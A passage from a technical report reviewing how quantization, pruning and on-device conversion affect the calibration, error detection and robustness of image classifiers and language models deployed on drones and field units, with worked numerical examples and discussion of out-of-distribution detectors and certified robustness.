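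The paper defines the loss rate inconsistently. Its formula divides the lost answers by all the questions in a group, but its text describes the rate as a share of previously correct answers. The text is almost certainly right, because the original Llama model answered only 26.0% of the questions correctly and so could not have lost correct answers on 35% of them. If so, 4-bit GPTQ turned about 5.8% of all answers from right to wrong, close to the 7% in a typical comparison from Singh's collection.

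Wu and colleagues calculated the confidence figures by adjusting the model's raw probabilities. They used 20% of the questions, about 2,800, to measure how often answers at each level of raw confidence were right. For example, if answers with a raw confidence of 0.80 were right 45% of the time, their confidence became 0.45. This method, isotonic regression, needs labelled questions similar to those in the test. A field unit may have no such labels and would then have to rely on raw confidence, which could be much less accurate.

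The table includes only wrong answers, and a calibrated model gets half of its 50% answers wrong, so a confidence of 0.5 here does not by itself show overconfidence. But a crew that checked only the least confident answers would miss many of the lost answers, because their confidence was about twice the 4-bit model's expected average over all questions. After recalibration, that average should be close to the model's accuracy, which was at least 20% and probably no more than 26%.

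Confidence sometimes rose with stronger compression. When Wu and colleagues removed 15% of the layers of Qwen3 8B instead of 10%, the share of lost answers rose from 58.3% to 61.2%. Median confidence in the lost answers about little-known subjects also rose, from 0.62 to 0.72.

### When a lower calibration error is bad news

The same study found that ECE fell in 100 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting on PopQA. That sounds reassuring, but ECE can fall because a model has stopped working. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after severe compression:

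| Model | Answers | Confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 80% | 350 (70%) | 10 points |
| Original | 500 | 40% | 150 (30%) | 10 points |
| Compressed | 1,000 | 4% | 20 (2%) | 2 points |

The original model's ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10, and the compressed model's is 0.02. By this measure, the compressed model is five times better calibrated, although it gets only 20 answers right, compared with 500 for the original.

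With 2-bit GPTQ, Llama's accuracy fell to about 1%, and its median confidence in lost answers about little-known subjects was near 3%. Some of the largest improvements in expected calibration error (ECE) came from collapsed models like this one. A crew that sees 3% confidence will at least know not to use the answer. With OmniQuant, another 2-bit method, Llama's accuracy was below 2%, but its median confidence in lost answers stayed around 40%. That is surprisingly high for recalibrated confidence, which should average about 2% over all the questions.

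ECE can also improve without a collapse. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models. The Mistral and Llama models often became less well calibrated with little loss of accuracy. Mistral, for example, lost only 1.1 points of accuracy on easy school science questions after the removal of eight layers. The Qwen models became better calibrated on tests of whether a text is positive or negative. Tropeano and colleagues suggest this was because the models' confidence and accuracy fell together.

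Some of those tests were already unstable before compression. Removing one layer from Llama 2 raised its accuracy on film reviews from 62.3% to 78.0%, but it had probably not become much better at reading reviews. The possible answers are only a word or two long, so a small change in the model's scores can change many answers. Changes in ECE on such a test are therefore weak evidence of how pruning affects confidence in general.

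### Pruned image networks

The results most favourable to compression come from image classifiers. In *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10, pruned them by up to 70% and retrained them for 40 passes through the labelled images, repeating each experiment three times. When they removed single weights, expected calibration error (ECE) was lower than the unpruned network's at every level of pruning. When they removed whole groups of weights (filters or channels), ECE was similar or lower up to about 40% or 50% pruning, and not much higher beyond that.

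They also tested the networks on images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, including noise, blur and simulated weather, at five levels of severity. The pruned networks were about as well calibrated as the originals at every level. Pruning also didn't reduce accuracy much, except in one network, whose accuracy began to fall when it lost about 60% of its channels.

However, damage to the images had a far larger effect than pruning. Accuracy fell from over 90% on clean images to below 55% on the most severely damaged ones, and ECE rose by more than 400%, which would turn an error of 0.04 into one of more than 0.20. A pruned classifier on a drone might therefore be as reliable as the original in thick fog, but a crew should not trust either version in those conditions.

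It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from pruning. The pruned networks had 40 extra passes of training at a low learning rate, and Mitra and colleagues don't describe an unpruned network that received the same extra training. The pruning percentages can also overstate how much of a network was removed. In one network, "50%" filter pruning removed half the filters only from certain layers in the first of three stages, so most of the network stayed intact.

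The result fits what Arora and colleagues found with noisy labels, where pruning made overconfident networks less confident. But both groups retrained their networks with labels, which a unit in the field may not have.

### Quantized image networks

Quantization without retraining gave worse results. Kuang and Wong (2023), in *On Calibration of Modern Quantized Efficient Neural Networks*, tested three compact network designs on everyday photographs and on images of tissue from bowel cancer patients. They used 8 bits for both the weights and the signals between layers, then 4 bits for the weights only, then 4 bits for both. Calibration and accuracy generally worsened as the number of bits fell, and calibration was especially poor with 4-bit signals.

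On the everyday photographs, MobileOne was the best calibrated of the three designs at full precision, but its quantized versions were very poorly calibrated. Testing the original model's confidence therefore cannot replace testing the compressed model's.

Quantization can change many of a network's answers while hardly reducing its accuracy. *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks* (Xia, Ha and colleagues, 2021) offers a partial explanation. Quantization adds small errors to the network's scores, which first change answers where the top two scores were close. These answers have low confidence and are often already wrong, so changing them has little effect on accuracy. Language models seem to behave similarly. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research which found that 4-bit GPTQ quantization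 had the greatest effect on inputs where the original model was already uncertain.

Overconfidence can even reduce the accuracy lost to quantization. Suppose quantization changes 100 answers that each had 50% confidence. If the original network was calibrated, 50 of them were right, and all 50 correct answers are lost. If it was overconfident and only 30 were right, only 30 are lost. A developer who chooses a network by its accuracy after quantization may therefore favour an overconfident one. Xia and colleagues compared only a few networks, and the most overconfident ones were also trained on a different dataset, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

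### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A crew that can check only some of a model's answers needs the wrong ones to have lower confidence than the right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. When used to detect errors, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

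Suppose a model classifies five vehicles:

| Vehicle | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | right |
| B | 97% | right |
| C | 96% | wrong |
| D | 95% | right |
| E | 90% | wrong |

A right answer can be paired with a wrong one in six ways, and the right answer has higher confidence in five of them, all except D paired with C. The AUROC is therefore 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, which is good. But the average confidence is 95.4% and only 60% of the answers are right, so the model is overconfident by 35 points. A crew that acts on anything above 85% would act on both errors. With enough labels, the crew could learn to act only on answers above 96%, but it can't find that threshold without them.

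Conversely, a model that gives every answer the same confidence can have an ECE of zero, even though its AUROC is 0.5.

Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, measured how well entropy separated right from wrong answers in language models of different sizes and precisions. One test used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. They also altered the questions in 15 ways, including typing errors, slang, emoji and words in other languages. The unquantized Llama 3 models had these scores:

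| Parameters | Accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy, heavily altered questions | AUROC, heavily altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.338 | 0.683 | 0.078 | 0.578 |
| 3 billion | 0.549 | 0.722 | 0.189 | 0.608 |
| 8 billion | 0.691 | 0.715 | 0.283 | 0.640 |
| 70 billion | 0.728 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.595 |

The largest model was the most accurate, but its entropy barely helped to find its errors. This result is odd because the AUROC rose when the questions became harder to read. The entropy was averaged over up to 20 generated tokens, so any text after the answer may have distorted it.

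For a given amount of memory, medium-sized models at 4 bits had the highest AUROC. Ayadi and colleagues attribute this to 4-bit models having twice as many parameters as 8-bit models of the same size in memory, while their output probabilities remain close to those of the original models. At 2 bits, the probabilities diverge too far for the extra parameters to compensate. The pattern also appeared in two other model families, although 3 bits sometimes did well in one of them.

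The exact position of the peak is uncertain. The curves for the Llama models have three adjustable coefficients and are fitted to at most four model sizes, so they would fit almost any results fairly well. The main graphs also show only the best quantization method at each precision. This tends to inflate the 4-bit scores relative to the unquantized model's, because several methods were tested at 4 bits and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. In separate comparisons of single methods, however, 4-bit models still often matched or beat their originals.

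On altered questions, the 4-bit versions of the 8-billion-parameter model were about as accurate as the original, and three of the five quantization methods improved AUROC. The claim that quantization makes models more robust to typing errors therefore applies more to detecting wrong answers than to accuracy. Better detection could help a medic typing in gloves on a handheld unit, but heavy alterations still cut the original model's accuracy by more than half.

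Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, report less favourable results for 4-bit quantization. They compared eight language models with their quantized versions on nine tests. With four standard quantization methods, ECE was worse than the original model's in 58% to 67% of the 72 combinations of model and test. Quantization also reduced the gap between average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. A smaller gap leaves a crew less room for error when setting a confidence threshold, though it does not necessarily lower AUROC, which depends only on how answers are ranked by confidence.

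### Why the studies disagree

The effect of compression on calibration depends on how well calibrated the original model was. For example, if compression lowers average confidence by 10 points and accuracy by 2, a model that starts with 90% confidence and 80% accuracy ends with 80% confidence and 78% accuracy, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2. If the model had started at 80% for both, the same compression would create a gap of 8 points. Image classifiers are often overconfident before compression, so lower confidence can improve their calibration more than it would for a model that is already well calibrated.

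Retraining is probably another major cause. Mitra and colleagues retrained their pruned networks and saw calibration improve. Ayadi and colleagues also pruned language models with Wanda and SparseGPT, which involve no retraining, and both accuracy and reliability fell as they removed more weights. However, none of these studies compared the same pruned model with and without retraining, and their models and tests also differed.

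Retraining on labels does not guarantee good calibration either. In the Army-funded experiment, the lightly pruned language model retrained on correct answers memorised nearly all of its 9,741 questions and was probably overconfident. Memorisation was harder for the image networks, which trained on 50,000 photographs that the researchers randomly cropped and flipped.

The severity of compression is difficult to compare across methods because the same method and setting can affect models very differently. Storing weights at four bits each may do little harm to a large language model but ruin a compact image classifier. Effects also vary among language models. When Wu and colleagues removed 20% of the layers with a method that ranks them by importance, Llama lost 78.9% of its previously correct answers, while Qwen lost no more than 24.3%.

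The measures also assess different properties, so a model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Confidence in lost answers covers only the errors that compression introduced. Yang and colleagues also measure how closely a quantized model follows its original, which can be useful when an organisation has already tested and approved the original. For a crew with a fixed confidence threshold, the most important figure is the accuracy of the answers above it, which none of these scores gives directly.

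### Choosing quantization data to preserve uncertainty

Developers can try to protect a model's confidence before they quantize it. Yang and colleagues did this by changing the calibration set used for quantization. They ran the original model on candidate samples and gave each a doubt score, which is 1 minus the gap between the two highest probabilities. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 give a score of 0.98, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.10. High-doubt samples provide the quantization software with cases where a small error could change the answer.

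The method worked best on a test in which the model had to decide whether a passage contained the answer to a question. With encyclopedia text as the calibration set, the quantized models agreed with the originals 74.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 85.0% with a mixture of 75% high-doubt examples and 25% general text and questions, but was 80.8% with high-doubt examples alone.

On ordinary multiple-choice questions, that mixture gave 81.8% agreement, compared with 83.6% for randomly chosen questions in the format of the task. It also did not improve calibration overall. ECE was worse than the original model's in 62.5% of the 72 combinations, compared with 58.3% for encyclopedia text. A unit might still find the method useful if one decision matters most, such as whether a handheld assistant should answer a question or refer it to a person. Most of the selection needs no labels, but it needs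 inputs that resemble the task. The method also preserves the original model's overconfidence along with its justified uncertainty.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence after compression. Like distillation, it divides the raw scores $z_i$ by a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives a vehicle raw scores of 4 for "tank", 1 for "gun" and 0 for "truck". At a temperature $T$ of 1, the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, the scores are halved to 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The answer is still "tank", but confidence has fallen by 20 percentage points. A temperature below 1 would raise it above 0.94.

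Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled data. In this example, a temperature of 2 would be about right if 74% of vehicles with such scores were tanks. The method fits only one number, so it needs fewer labels than retraining.

But those labels must come from data similar to what the model processes in the field. If the unit moves to an area with many decoys, only half the vehicles with the same scores might be tanks, yet the model would still report 74%. The calculation would not reveal this change without new labels. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) gives a similar warning about conformal prediction, a method that returns sets of possible answers. It advises developers not to claim that compression preserves reliability when the labelled data do not match the deployment data, and notes that a system can meet its overall target while failing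 on a rare group.

In Kuang and Wong's tests on everyday photographs, temperature scaling corrected the confidence of most of the quantized networks. It did not correct MobileOne with 4-bit weights, which started with a very large gap between confidence and accuracy. On the tissue images, large gaps remained in all the networks with 4-bit weights and signals.

The method also cannot correct wrong answers, because it never changes which score is highest. Yang and colleagues fitted the best temperature for each model and test, which improved calibration but left every answer the same. More flexible methods can change answers, but they generally need more labels because they have more numbers to fit. One raised average accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 68.3% to 70.3%, although agreement with the original models fell from 82.5% to 77.7%.

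No adjustment of the final scores can restore a distinction that pruning has removed. Suppose the original network distinguished tanks from self-propelled guns by hull shape, and pruning deleted the neurons that detected it. The pruned network now gives the same scores to images of 60 tanks and 40 guns, and labels them all as tanks with 95% confidence. If these are the only two classes, dividing the scores by a temperature of about 7.3 lowers the confidence to 60%, which matches the accuracy. This helps because a crew would now send all 100 images to an analyst instead of acting on them. But the tanks and guns still receive the same confidence, so the crew cannot tell which 40 labels are wrong. To recover the distinction, developers would have to retrain the network on examples of both vehicles or return to a less heavily pruned version.

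## Tests under unfamiliar conditions

In the field, images may be worse than in the labelled test, familiar objects may appear in different proportions, or something may appear that was not in the model's training data. Compression can make the model even less reliable in all three cases, but each needs a different test.

### Degraded images, changed proportions and new objects

Smoke, rain and motion blur degrade images of objects that the model was trained to recognise. Degraded input is the easiest change to test because the correct answer is still one of the model's classes, and developers can imitate the damage by adding noise or blur to labelled photographs.

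The proportions of known classes can also change while each class looks the same as before. For example, a damage classifier trained on images in which half the buildings were damaged might give a house an 80% chance of damage, or odds of 4 to 1. In the Florida and Missouri drone exercise, only about one building in ten had any damage, so the odds of damage before anyone looked at an image were about 1 to 9, compared with 1 to 1 in training. The classifier's odds should therefore be divided by nine, giving 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. Without this correction, the classifier will overestimate the chance of damage even when every image is sharp. The correction needs no labels for individual buildings, but someone has to estimate what proportion are damaged.

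A new mix of vehicles can also reveal damage from compression that a test missed. If compression lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on self-propelled guns and not at all on other vehicles, a test set in which 5% of the vehicles are guns shows a loss of one point. At an artillery position where 40% of the vehicles are guns, the loss is eight points.

New vehicles and decoys do not belong to any of the classes a model can choose from. If a classifier's only classes are trucks, tanks and guns, its probabilities for those three must add up to 100%, so it might label a rocket launcher a truck with 97% confidence. A sharper image would not fix this error, because the classifier has no label for rocket launchers.

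### Drones that look like birds

The O1 is a small surveillance drone that resembles a crow and flaps its wings instead of using propellers. Its maker, Ornadyne, flew it against other companies' detection systems at a US Air Force exercise in California in September 2026. In *Drones built to look like birds evaded detection*, Nieberg (2026) quotes a co-founder as saying that people and counter-drone systems can mistake the drone for a bird. According to an Air Force photo caption, it can "spoof an aviary flight profile to modern radars".

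These accounts describe wrong classification more than a failure to detect the drone. Antipov (2026) reports in *Каждая ворона может оказаться вражеским дроном* that the head of Ornadyne said the systems registered the drone as a bird. Antipov explains that spinning propellers produce a characteristic radar reflection, which the O1 lacks, so a radar can detect the drone and still misidentify it. If the system discards birds to avoid false alarms, the operator never sees the drone.

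*如何让“仿生鸟”现形* (廖 and 唐, 2026), an article in the Chinese military's newspaper, describes radars that discard such objects even earlier, because they ignore small targets below a certain speed. Retraining a classifier would not help, because the object never reaches it. 廖 and 唐 recommend pairing the radar with visible-light and infrared cameras, and listening for the steady hum of a motor.

The evidence from the exercise is limited and comes mainly from the manufacturer. Antipov notes that the organisers did not disclose the types of sensor, the distances or the number of errors. It is also unclear from the accounts whether any sensors used a compressed AI model.

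### Pruning and degraded images

Controlled experiments on pruning produced two apparently opposite answers in 2021. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, measured how much of a network they could remove before its accuracy fell more than half a point below the original's. They did this first on ordinary test images and then on images with artificial noise, blur, weather and other damage, mostly at the middle of five levels of severity. The table converts their results for removing single weights into the lowest safe retention:

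| Network | Training data | Ordinary images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 15.1% | 33.3% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 2.0% | 19.1% |
| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 14.2% | 36.4% |

VGG16 needed almost ten times as many weights to keep its accuracy on damaged images as on undamaged ones. The figures for damaged images are averages, and some kinds of damage had a much larger effect. With certain types of noise, almost any pruning lowered ResNet20's accuracy by more than half a percentage point, although people could still recognise the objects easily.

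Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning if conditions may change unexpectedly in use. This advice is hard to follow on a small drone, where the alternative to a pruned network is usually a smaller one. They found a partial remedy in adding some kinds of damage to the training images. With this training, ResNet20 could again lose about 85% of its weights, even when they tested it on other kinds of damage. However, those other kinds fell into the same broad categories of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, so the result may not extend to thick smoke, for example.

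In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They compared six pruning methods on five networks, removed between 50% and 95% of the weights, and trained five copies for each setting. Two conventional methods, which prune during training or once at the end, made the networks less robust to damaged CIFAR-10 images. Two "rewinding" methods, which repeat the original training schedule after each cut, moderately improved both accuracy and robustness. One of them also resets the remaining weights to their values from early in training. The largest gains in robustness came from methods that start with a random network and choose which weights to keep without training their values, though accuracy on ordinary images was sometimes slightly lower.

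The number of spare parameters probably matters more to the disagreement than the pruning method. Diffenderfer and colleagues expect pruned networks to be robust only when the original is large enough for its task, and the wide WRN16-8 lost little in Liebenwein and colleagues' experiment. The pruning method can't fully explain the disagreement, because Liebenwein and colleagues repeated the original training schedule after each round of pruning, which closely resembles one of the rewinding methods that worked well for Diffenderfer and colleagues.

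The two groups also measured robustness differently. Diffenderfer and colleagues averaged accuracy over 15 kinds of image damage, while Liebenwein and colleagues looked for how much pruning was safe for each kind separately. A pruned network's average accuracy can therefore improve even if the network still fails on images with sensor noise. If a crew expects smoke, its supplier should test the pruned network on smoky images rather than rely on an average.

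### Quantization and degraded images

In Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, a project with some funding from a US Army Research Laboratory agreement, the damage from quantization was much greater on poor images. The researchers quantized the weights of DeiT-S, an image classifier, and tested it on ImageNet photographs with reduced contrast or one of three kinds of noise, all at the highest severity. Averaging their four results gives:

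| Version of DeiT-S | Ordinary images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9% | 34.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 78.9% | 29.5% |
| 3-bit weights | 73.6% | 12.1% |

At 4 bits, the model lost 0.9 points on ordinary images and 4.5 points across four kinds of damaged images. At 3 bits, it lost 6.2 and 21.9 points. The researchers chose these four kinds of damage because the 4-bit model did worst on them, so a typical loss would be smaller. A developer who tested the 4-bit model only on ordinary images might well have approved it.

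*Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) analyses a simple linear model that suggests why this happens. Rounding adds an error to each weight, which is multiplied by the weight's input, including any noise in it. If rounding changes a weight from −0.31 to −0.40, an input of 1 shifts the output by −0.09, and noise that raises the input to 2 doubles the shift. Removing one bit roughly doubles the spacing, φ, between the allowed values. If the errors are spread evenly over an interval of width φ, their variance is φ²/12, so doubling the spacing quadruples the variance.

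Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues also tried to repair the 4-bit model. They froze it and trained a small correction to its final layer on 5% of the labelled ImageNet training images, none of them damaged. The correction recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost to low contrast, but no more than 0.4 of the roughly 4 points lost to each type of noise. A 6-kilobyte version of the correction, small enough for a unit to receive over a very poor link, recovered about 0.8 of the 4.0 points lost on a separate test with sketches.

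The gain may not come entirely from repairing damage from quantization. The same software shrank another network, ResNet50, only from 97.8 to 91.0 megabytes, so it left most of that network unquantized. The correction still raised ResNet50's accuracy on one type of noise by 7.4 points, to well above the original network's. The correction might also improve the original DeiT-S, but the researchers do not report that comparison.

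Other results on noise show the opposite. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) applied 16 quantization methods to ten models that match images with text. Using 8 bits for weights and signals raised accuracy on artificially damaged images by a relative 8.9% on average. The researchers suggest that rounding removes fine detail from the model's internal signals, so noise in that detail has less effect.

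Several differences could explain this. Bouguerra and colleagues quantized to 8 bits instead of 4 and tested on images with damage of medium severity. Half of their methods retrained the model with the rounding included. They also calculated the gain only from quantized models that had lost less than 2% of their accuracy on ordinary images, which left out the worst failures.

The two studies agree better on changes of style and content. In the tests by Bouguerra and colleagues, sketches, artworks and unusually difficult photographs reduced accuracy more after quantization, and the 4-bit DeiT-S lost 4.0 points on sketches. If fine detail distinguishes one vehicle from another, a model that is less affected by noise because it has lost that detail may be less accurate on a new variant.

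Bouguerra and colleagues also tested whether quantized models rely more on the background by comparing their accuracy on animals in usual and unusual surroundings. The relative gap is the drop in accuracy divided by the accuracy in usual surroundings, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a gap of 25%. Simple quantization widened this gap by 2.6 percentage points with 8-bit weights and 12.5 percentage points with 4-bit weights. A model that partly recognises tanks by muddy tracks might therefore do worse in a city after compression. One method that rotates the signals before rounding them avoided the problem at 8 and 6 bits but not at 4.

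### Robots in changed surroundings

Drones and robots increasingly use models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. *LoopQ* (2026) tested quantized versions of such models on simulated robot tasks, then changed the camera angle, lighting, objects or instructions. These changes lowered the success rate by 9 to 17 percentage points for one model, π0.5, and by 40 to 44 for another, UniVLA.

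Quantization sometimes added to these losses. One method designed for this type of model lost a further 10.8 points when the camera angle changed and 6.6 when the instruction changed. General-purpose 4-bit methods did much better on two of the models, where only 3 of 56 comparisons showed a significant change, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. But on UniVLA, the general-purpose method AWQ lost 8.6 points when the lighting changed.

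AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample data to guide compression, were not significantly more robust than plain rounding on any of the four models tested. The software that ran the model also affected robustness, so results from a desktop computer may not apply to a drone that uses different software.

Testing a model on distorted images before compressing it may be an easy way to spot one that will tolerate quantization poorly. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) compared two ResNet18 networks that had similar accuracy on ordinary images but differed in how well they tolerated quantization. The less tolerant network also tended to do worse on blurred, noisy or rotated images. Two networks are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could use such a test to decide which models to examine more closely.

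### Aerial, radar and disaster images

These experiments used everyday photographs, drawings and simulated robots, not aerial, thermal or radar images. The tests that Manzini and colleagues ran for CLARKE on four unseen disasters are much closer to emergency work. But they did not compare a compressed model with its original, so they show how difficult a new disaster is for a model, but not how much further compression reduces performance.

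To separate the effect of compression from that of unfamiliar conditions, testers need the accuracy of both the original and the compressed model on both familiar and unfamiliar data. In the DeiT-S example, 4-bit quantization lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on ordinary images and 4.5 on damaged ones, so 3.6 points of the loss appeared only under the changed conditions. CLARKE's developers already have labels for the four unseen disasters and could do the same calculation for a compressed copy. For radar, developers could train on simulated data and compare the original and compressed models on a small set of labelled real measurements.

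### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Some systems include a detector that flags inputs that do not resemble the training data. It scores each input, using a measure such as the model's confidence, and flags any that score below a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold using familiar images, for example so that 5% of them trigger a false alarm.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs work much better when the inputs are very different from the training data than when they are only slightly different. In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a detector for the standard ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.97 on images very different from the training classes and 0.84 on similar ones. AUROC here measures how well the detector separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, not right answers from wrong ones. A new type of tank would probably be among the harder cases, and a good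 decoy would probably be harder still.

Compression can make a detector's threshold wrong even if the detector still separates the two groups equally well. Suppose familiar images have an average score of 10, unfamiliar ones have an average of 7, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 8.36 gives the original model 5% false alarms. If compression then raises or lowers every score by 0.5 and nobody changes the threshold, the results are:

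| Model | AUROC | False alarms on familiar images | Unfamiliar images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 5% | 91% |
| Compressed, scores 0.5 lower | 0.98 | 13% | 97% |
| Compressed, scores 0.5 higher | 0.98 | 1.6% | 80% |

The last case is the most dangerous because the crew sees fewer alarms while the detector misses more than twice as many unfamiliar objects.

Bouguerra and colleagues provide some evidence that compression changes a model's scores. Quantization without retraining generally left their models' raw scores, which many detectors use, on the wrong scale. They also found a correlation of 0.994 between a model's accuracy and its ability to detect unfamiliar images. But they measured detection mainly with AUROC, which does not depend on any one threshold, so their results do not show how well a threshold carried over from the original model would work.

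Resetting the threshold requires no class labels. A developer can run a few hundred familiar images through the compressed model on the actual device and choose the score that flags 5% of them. Someone has to check that the images are ordinary, because the new threshold will be too low if the sample already contains many new vehicles.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a drone records 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are a new type. The original detector in the table catches about 9 of the 10 but flags 5% of the other 9,990, or about 500, so around 98% of its alarms are false. With the compressed model whose scores are 0.5 lower, false alarms rise to about 1,260.

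A stricter threshold gives the crew fewer alarms to check, but the detector misses more targets. To limit false alarms to 0.1%, or about 10 vehicles, the threshold would have to fall to 6.91. The detector would then catch only about 5 of the 10 new vehicles. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many alarms the crew can check and the consequences of missing a vehicle.

### Proofs of robustness for compressed models

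A mathematical proof can cover every small change to an image, not only the images in a test. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) presents CACTUS, a method that trains a network so that such proofs remain possible after pruning or quantization.

One way to prove that a model's answer will not change is to replace each input with a range and calculate the range of possible outputs. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.9 and −0.1, and both of its inputs can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. Its lowest output is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1.1, or 0.70, and its highest is 0.9 × 1.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.90. The software passes this range on to the next layer. If the lowest possible final score for "tank" is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed change can alter the answer. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated ranges may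 be wider than the real ones.

For pruning, CACTUS training works as follows:

1. Make a copy of the current network and remove a random share of its weights, between 25% and 75%.
2. Run labelled images through both versions.
3. Calculate the usual loss and a second loss that penalises possible changes of answer.
4. Average the losses of the two versions, update the full network, and start again with a new copy.

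Rounding does not provide the gradients that training needs, so for quantization CACTUS searches for the small change in the weights that does the most harm and trains the network to withstand it. Rounding to steps of size $q$ moves each weight by at most $q/2$. If the search's limit on changes is at least $q/2$, its range includes the quantized network, and the worst change in that range is at least as harmful as the rounding. CACTUS only approximates the worst change, however, so Xu and Singh still have to verify each compressed network after training.

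They compared CACTUS with SABR, a method that trains for provable robustness but ignores compression. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network is right and no allowed change can make it wrong. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Largest change per colour value | Version | SABR | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 255 levels | Original | 62.8% | 60.7% |
| 2 of 255 levels | 8-bit | 17.9% | 58.3% |
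| 8 of 255 levels | Original | 35.1% | 32.7% |
| 8 of 255 levels | 8-bit | 1.1% | 28.8% |

These gaps probably overstate the benefit of CACTUS. Even 16-bit conversion, which normally changes very little, cut SABR's ordinary accuracy from 79.2% to 67.2% at the smaller limit, so the quantization may have been unusually harsh. With a ResNet-18, the 8-bit certified accuracies at that limit were much closer, at 44.8% for CACTUS and 41.2% for SABR. With one type of pruning, which removed 70% of the individual weights in each layer, certified accuracy at the larger limit was 32.5% for CACTUS and 31.7% for SABR, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

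The proofs cover only a narrow class of changes. At the larger limit, each colour value can change by about 3% of its full range, which is hard for a person to see. Thick smoke changes many pixels far more than that, and a small camera movement can do the same to pixels along the sharp edge of a vehicle. The images were also tiny: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and a reduced version of ImageNet.

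A proof of stability also does not show that an answer is right. The experiment had labels to show which stable answers were correct, but a unit in the field would not. If a compressed network mistakes an inflatable tank for a real one with 99% confidence, the software might still prove that no small change to the image would alter that answer.

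## Tests on edge hardware and reports from the field

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on a desktop computer or server, but the model that later runs on a drone is not quite the same one. A network typically goes through these steps on its way to the device:

1. Software exports the network to an exchange format such as ONNX, as a list of operations and weights.
2. A converter merges neighbouring operations. If one multiplies a signal by 0.9 and the next subtracts 0.3 and doubles the result, the converter replaces both with 1.8 times the signal minus 0.6.
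3. If the device works with 8-bit integers, the converter quantizes the weights and signals.
4. Operations that the AI chip does not support run on the ordinary processor, or the converter replaces them with similar ones.
5. On the device, the camera's software corrects colours, removes noise and resizes each picture before the network receives it.

Merging operations does not change the result mathematically, and the chip multiplies and adds integers exactly. But after each layer it has to scale the sums back to 8 bits, and chips can round the scaled sums differently. If a scaled sum is 2.5, one chip may round it to 3 and another to 2. After dozens of layers, such differences can change the model's answer when the top two scores are close.

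### Changed answers after conversion

Conversion without quantization seems to be safe. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four common software packages. All 34 conversions at strict 32-bit precision gave the same answer as the original on every test input. With 8-bit integers, the results on 7,854 photographs depended heavily on the network and the package:

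| Package | ResNet 50: changed answers | ResNet 50: accuracy change, points | MobileNetV3: changed answers | MobileNetV3: accuracy change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 | 10.68% | −2.76 |
| ExecuTorch | 2.48% | −0.48 | 10.19% | −2.57 |
| ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 | 26.48% | −13.81 |
| TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 | 73.07% | −55.35 |

The ONNX Runtime version of ResNet 50 changed about 320 answers: 114 from right to wrong, 102 from wrong to right, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. The net loss was only 12 right answers, so the model would pass almost any accuracy test. MobileNetV3, a compact network for phones, lost accuracy with every package.

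TensorRT, Nvidia's package, degraded the networks most at 8 bits, which matters because many drones carry Nvidia's Jetson modules. At 16 bits, it changed no more than 0.33% of any network's answers. Rane used the packages' documented default settings, so tuning would probably reduce the losses.

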